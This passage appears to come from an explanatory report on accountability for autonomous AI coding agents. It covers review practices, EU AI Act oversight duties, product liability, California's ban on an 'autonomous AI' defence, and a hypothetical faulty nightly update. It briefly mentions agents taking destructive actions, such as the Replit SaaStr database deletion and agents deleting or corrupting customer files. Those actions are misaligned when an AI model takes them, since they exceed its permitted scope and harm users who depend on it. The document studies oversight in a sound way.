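Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to production, which it could do only because it controls the conditions in which a user's mistake causes an outage. It came close to acknowledging this in March 2026, after separate outages in its retail business, when it said that "our systems allowed" a user error to have a broader impact than it should have. It also said that only one of those incidents involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice that a tool drew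 from an outdated internal wiki. OSnews quotes a Financial Times report on an internal briefing note that listed new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". The note suggests that parts of the company knew of the general risk by March, but it concerned the retail outages, so it doesn't show what AWS knew in December.

Replit likewise changed its product after the SaaStr deletion, instead of relying on users to be more careful.

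### Assigning responsibility in advance

A team can avoid some of these disputes by deciding who is responsible before anything goes wrong. The simplest arrangement is to name an owner for each loop and another for each change it produces. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes leaving the final merge to people and permanently linking each AI-generated judgement to the person who authorised it. This makes it clear whom to ask, but a person with only three minutes per change could be blamed for errors they had little chance of catching.

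A second arrangement is to record the reasons for accepting a change. Osmani suggests an "accountability contract" that lists what the person accepting the change understood, the evidence for the decision and who was accountable. He also expects someone to be able to explain what they will do if the change is wrong. For a discount repair, the reviewer might write: "Checked that a coupon and a sale price together give one discount. Relied on this morning's test run. If wrong, switch off the new rule and correct the orders." Writing this takes a minute or two, and it is hard to do honestly without looking at how discounts combine.

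Current tools rarely record whether a person checked an agent's work and approved it. Farrag and Saber found nothing in the documents they collected that would show whether a user had done the checking the terms require. GitHub's audit log records that somebody submitted a review but not whether the review approved the change. Other readers retested eight of the study's claims that something was missing and refuted five, so findings of this kind need some caution. At the merge, two of the four agents require a person to act, one can let an agent approve changes below a chosen level of risk, and one only gives advice.

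The third arrangement is to give people the authority their duties require. Passi and Singh want organisations to specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its credentials, demand a rerun, inspect its records or contest its output, and to count this work as part of the job. In the nightly loop, a reviewer who can't keep up on Tuesday should be able to cancel Tuesday night's run without asking her manager. Passi and Singh also advise deployers to define in advance what counts as an incident and who may demand an independent review.

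Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, and look for responsibility in a different place for each. After a failure, the nightly loop's team could ask whether the designer left out a rule, the harness failed to pass it on, the agent broke it, or the reviewer missed the violation. The team could name someone in advance to investigate each possibility.

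There is little direct evidence that any of these arrangements reduces errors. Amazon's statement gives no results for its new peer review rule. Farrag and Saber cite older research on ordinary code review, which is the closest evidence. In three open-source projects, parts of the software had more defects after release when reviewers had participated little in reviewing their changes, for example by approving them without discussion. This suggests that active review helps, but those parts may have differed in other ways, and the research did not test the effect of named owners or written reasons.

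A team could test this itself by requiring a written reason for a random half of its changes. It would plant a few harmless faults in both halves and compare how many the reviewers catch. It should also measure the extra time and read a sample of the reasons. If most of them say "looks good, tests pass", writing them has not helped reviewers understand the changes.

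## Legal duties of oversight and liability for harm

Naming an owner for every change a team's loop makes doesn't settle who is liable when a customer sues. Liability depends partly on rules about supervising an AI system before anything goes wrong, and partly on rules about who pays afterwards. The EU has recently adopted both kinds of rules, and California has removed one possible defense.

### Oversight duties under the EU AI Act

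The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan. It divides the oversight duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Suppose a company runs a loop that ranks new job applications every night and prepares rejection letters. The left column lists what the system's overseers would have to be able to do under Article 14.

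| What an overseer must be able to do | In the hiring loop |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies | A recruiter knows that the agent misreads career breaks, and gets an alert if rejections double |
| Remain aware that people tend to over-rely on such systems | Her training includes wrong rankings that earlier recruiters accepted |
| Interpret the output correctly | She can see which parts of an application affected its rank |
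| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can restore a rejected candidate before any letter goes out |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | A stop command ends the run and holds all the letters |

These abilities are required "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build the measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

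Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter who has an hour to check 500 rankings arguably lacks that support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that they are subject to the system.

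None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before that date. Under the amended Article 113, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

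### Why many coding loops fall outside

Under Annex III of the EU AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, so a loop isn't high-risk just because it works all night without supervision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the annex's list of uses as exhaustive, and ordinary software development is not on it. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

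*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) mainly identifies two other sets of rules for coding agents. Article 50 of the AI Act requires some AI systems to disclose that they are AI or to mark what they generate. The Cyber Resilience Act, a security law for products with digital elements, matters if the agent's code ends up in such a product. An agent with the same architecture would be high-risk under the AI Act if it screened CVs.

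The annex lists critical digital infrastructure, but the Commission reads this narrowly. The AI must be a safety component, and a member state must have identified the organisation using it as critical. An AI fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre can qualify, but a system that manages trouble tickets doesn't. A loop that repairs a cloud company's billing software therefore probably wouldn't be covered, even though a mistake could affect thousands of customers.

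If the hiring loop's purpose is on the high-risk list, an approval gate doesn't change its classification, however many recruiters check its work, except in narrow cases involving procedural or preparatory tasks. A designer also can't avoid the rules by giving each step to a separate agent, because the Commission would assess agents that work together toward a high-risk purpose as one system.

A coding loop can also become high-risk if its use changes. Under the Commission's draft, a team that bought a general coding agent and set it to rank CVs could take on a provider's duties by changing the agent's purpose. According to Nannini and colleagues, the high-risk employment category also covers performance monitoring. A team that plants errors to test its reviewers should therefore take legal advice before letting an agent score each reviewer.

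If a company markets its agent as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft guidelines would treat those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes this as effectively a presumption against broadly marketed systems and warns that it may set a high bar.

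### Whether designing the loop counts as oversight

Baum and colleagues argue that setting an agent's rules in advance can be a form of human oversight under Article 14. They imagine an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and declines meetings for her. Each refusal has a good reason, but over a week they fall mostly on students, who tend to ask at short notice. She would not see the pattern if she approved the refusals one at a time, and if she reviewed them later, she would see it only after the agent had turned the students away. She needs to tell the agent beforehand that supervising students has priority, then inspect the results and revise her instructions.

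The wording of Article 14 partly supports this argument. It does not require a person to approve every action, and it allows measures that the provider built in before the sale. But it requires that people be able to oversee the system during use, override its output and stop it. Baum and colleagues treat advance rules as a complement to human intervention, and their rules include conditions under which the agent must hand control back to a person.

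On that reading, a designer who wrote careful instructions for the hiring loop but provided no alert and no way to stop it would probably not satisfy Article 14. A loop that holds every rejection letter until a recruiter has had a real chance to review it would be more likely to comply. A court could reject either conclusion. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

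*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) doubts that the list of abilities in Article 14 suits agents, because those abilities depend on people being able to understand what the system is doing in real time and to halt or reverse its actions. A designer can make reversal more realistic by delaying emails and deletions, but making a fast agent understandable as it works is much harder. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently comply with the Act.

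Article 14 also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The provider must enable overseers to stay aware of this bias, which is less than requiring them to resist it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call the resulting division of responsibility between providers and deployers asymmetric. A provider can warn about over-reliance, but the deployer controls the workload and deadlines that make it worse. Because people often approve dangerous requests, an on-screen warning would probably have little effect.

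If lawmakers expected people to over-rely on AI, a record that somebody clicked "approve" is weak evidence of effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments. For the hiring loop, a checklist could confirm that a stop command exists and that recruiters have had training. An experiment testing whether recruiters catch deliberately wrong rankings would be better evidence, but Article 14 sets no test or pass mark.

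Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's powers in advance, keep named people accountable, add technical controls and prepare users for their role. It recommends human approval at significant points, such as before irreversible actions, and regular checks that the oversight works. The framework has no legal force of its own, but it can serve as a checklist for a coding loop that the AI Act's high-risk rules don't cover.

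### Software under the Product Liability Directive

The AI Act's oversight rules impose duties on companies, while *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, gives people a right to compensation. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

The Directive counts software as a product and the company that develops it as a manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such code into its own commercial product is still liable for damage the code causes there.

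The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and the old directive of 1985 continues to apply to earlier ones. *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the original start date, which was a day later and would have left products from 9 December under neither directive. The transitional rule refers to when a product reached the market but doesn't explain when an update makes it a new product, so it is unclear which directive covers an app first sold in 2025 but updated every night.

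A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's instructions, its foreseeable use, the effect of other products connected to it, and any ability it has to keep learning after the sale. Releasing a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective.

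Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. This defence fails if the defect came from a software update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A company whose loop sends customers a new version every night therefore can't defend itself by showing that the app was sound when they bought it.

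Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, although member states may restrict it. An agent's unpredictability would probably not establish this defence if an ordinary test of the finished update would have exposed the fault.

A customer can find it very hard to prove what went wrong inside a company's software, so the Directive helps her in several ways.

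| What she shows | What follows |
|---|---|
| Enough facts to make her claim plausible | The company must disclose relevant evidence, and the court presumes a defect if it doesn't |
| A breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The court presumes a defect |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use | The court presumes a defect |
| A defect, and damage of a kind that typically results from it | The court presumes that the defect caused the damage |
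| That proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and that a defect or causal link is likely | The court presumes whichever of them she could not prove |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. A court can also order it to present evidence in an easily understandable form, which would help when the evidence is thousands of words of agent logs. The presumption in the second row could eventually connect the two EU laws. If a court treats Article 14 as a safety rule of this kind, it could presume that a high-risk system without a working stop function is defective when the lack of one is relevant to the damage.

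Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. This excludes much of the harm a coding loop can do, because the victims are often businesses.

### No defence of autonomy in California

California's Assembly Bill 316 added Civil Code section 1714.46, effective 1 January 2026. Under this section, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The wording is broad enough to cover a model builder, a company that changes the model and a business that runs it in a control loop.

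Under the section, a claimant still needs a legal ground, usually negligence, to hold the defendant liable for what the AI does. The California Senate Judiciary Committee points to the state's existing rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. A claimant who relies on this rule must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and harmed her by failing to meet it.

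The defendant keeps its other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If a company's agent deletes a customer's files, the company can't defend itself by arguing that the agent chose to do so, but it can argue that the files were already corrupt, that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, or that another firm supplied a faulty storage system. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Courts will have to distinguish permitted arguments about foreseeability from barred arguments about autonomy, since a company may describe the same unexpected action either way.

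A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a similar excuse in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt bought a ticket, relying on an answer from the airline's chatbot that he could apply for a bereavement fare afterwards. The airline refused because its policy did not allow this. It denied liability for the chatbot's information, which the tribunal took as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and found negligent misrepresentation. It awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

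The case, often cited in discussions of agents, came from a small-claims body whose decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot also did nothing beyond giving wrong information. The ruling is good support for holding a company responsible for its AI, but it doesn't settle how much care a company must take with an agent that changes files or moves money.

### What a contract can shift

Agent builders also use contracts, such as Cursor's terms, to pass responsibility to their customers. Software contracts commonly limit the damages a supplier must pay. Suppose a company pays €3,000 a year for a coding agent under a contract that limits the builder's liability to one year's fees. If a defect in the agent costs the company €80,000, it can recover at most €3,000 under the contract, unless national law overrides the limit.

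Such a clause binds the two companies that agreed to it, but not an injured member of the public. The Product Liability Directive forbids contract terms that limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to the injured person under the directive. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then try to recover a share from the others under national law, and their contracts may matter at that stage.

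A warning to review the agent's work can still help the builder, because a court considers a product's instructions and presentation when deciding what safety people were entitled to expect. The builder could argue that an agent sold with clear instructions to test its output is not defective merely because it sometimes writes bad code. This argument would be weaker if the builder had advertised the agent as safe to run unattended.

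### A faulty update

A small company in the EU starts selling a photo storage app in January 2027. Its nightly loop repairs bugs and, unlike the loop with a merge gate, releases any update that passes the automatic checks. One night an agent changes how the app stores images. The update passes because the tests use only small files, but it corrupts large photographs on customers' devices. Anna loses ten years of family pictures. Ben, a wedding photographer, loses pictures he owes to clients.

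The AI Act's high-risk duties don't help either of them, because storing photographs is not a high-risk use. Their best claims are different.

| Who sues whom | Ground | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Anna sues the app company | Product liability | Showing that the update corrupted her files |
| Anna sues the agent's builder | Product liability | Showing that the agent itself was defective and caused the loss |
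| Ben sues the app company | Contract or negligence under national law | Limits in the contract, or proving a lack of care |
| The app company sues the agent's builder | Contract, or recourse after paying Anna | The limit on liability, and its own failure to test large files |

Anna has a strong claim against the app company. An update that destroys the files the app is supposed to store looks like an obvious malfunction, so a court would probably presume a defect. The company can't avoid liability by showing that the app worked when she bought it. She can recover material losses, such as the €600 she pays a data recovery service. National law determines whether she can also recover money for the pictures' sentimental value. If she ignored clear warnings to keep a backup, the court may reduce the award.

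Her claim against the agent's builder is much weaker. The agent wrote the update but isn't part of the app, so it is probably a tool rather than a defective component. She would have to show that the agent itself was less safe than people are entitled to expect. If she succeeded, the builder could not reduce its liability to her by blaming the app company's poor tests, because the Directive doesn't allow a reduction for a third party's contribution.

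Ben can't claim under the Directive for his wedding pictures because they are professional data. He must rely on his contract with the app company or on national negligence law. He might argue that a careful company would have tested large files or released the update to a few customers first. Neither customer has much reason to sue the loop designer personally when the company that sold the app can pay.

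If the same thing happened in California, both customers could consider a negligence claim. The company could not argue that the agent had corrupted the files autonomously. It could argue that the fault was unforeseeable, but that argument would be hard to sustain if its records showed that an earlier update had damaged a large test file.

Several records could decide these claims.

| Record | What it could help to prove |
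|---|---|
| The version on each device and the time it was installed | Whether this update reached Anna's files before they were corrupted |
| The test results and the files used | That nobody tested large photographs |
| The loop's release rules | That the company chose to release updates without human approval |
| Earlier failures and customer complaints | That the company could have foreseen the damage |
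| The agent's commands, instructions and model version | Whether the agent broke an instruction or the company never gave one |
| Backup warnings shown to Anna | Whether she was partly at fault |

The company should keep these records for much longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems. Under the Directive, Anna has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Her right normally expires ten years after the product reached the market. If the loop deletes its logs after 30 days, the company may have no evidence to rebut a presumption that its update was defective.
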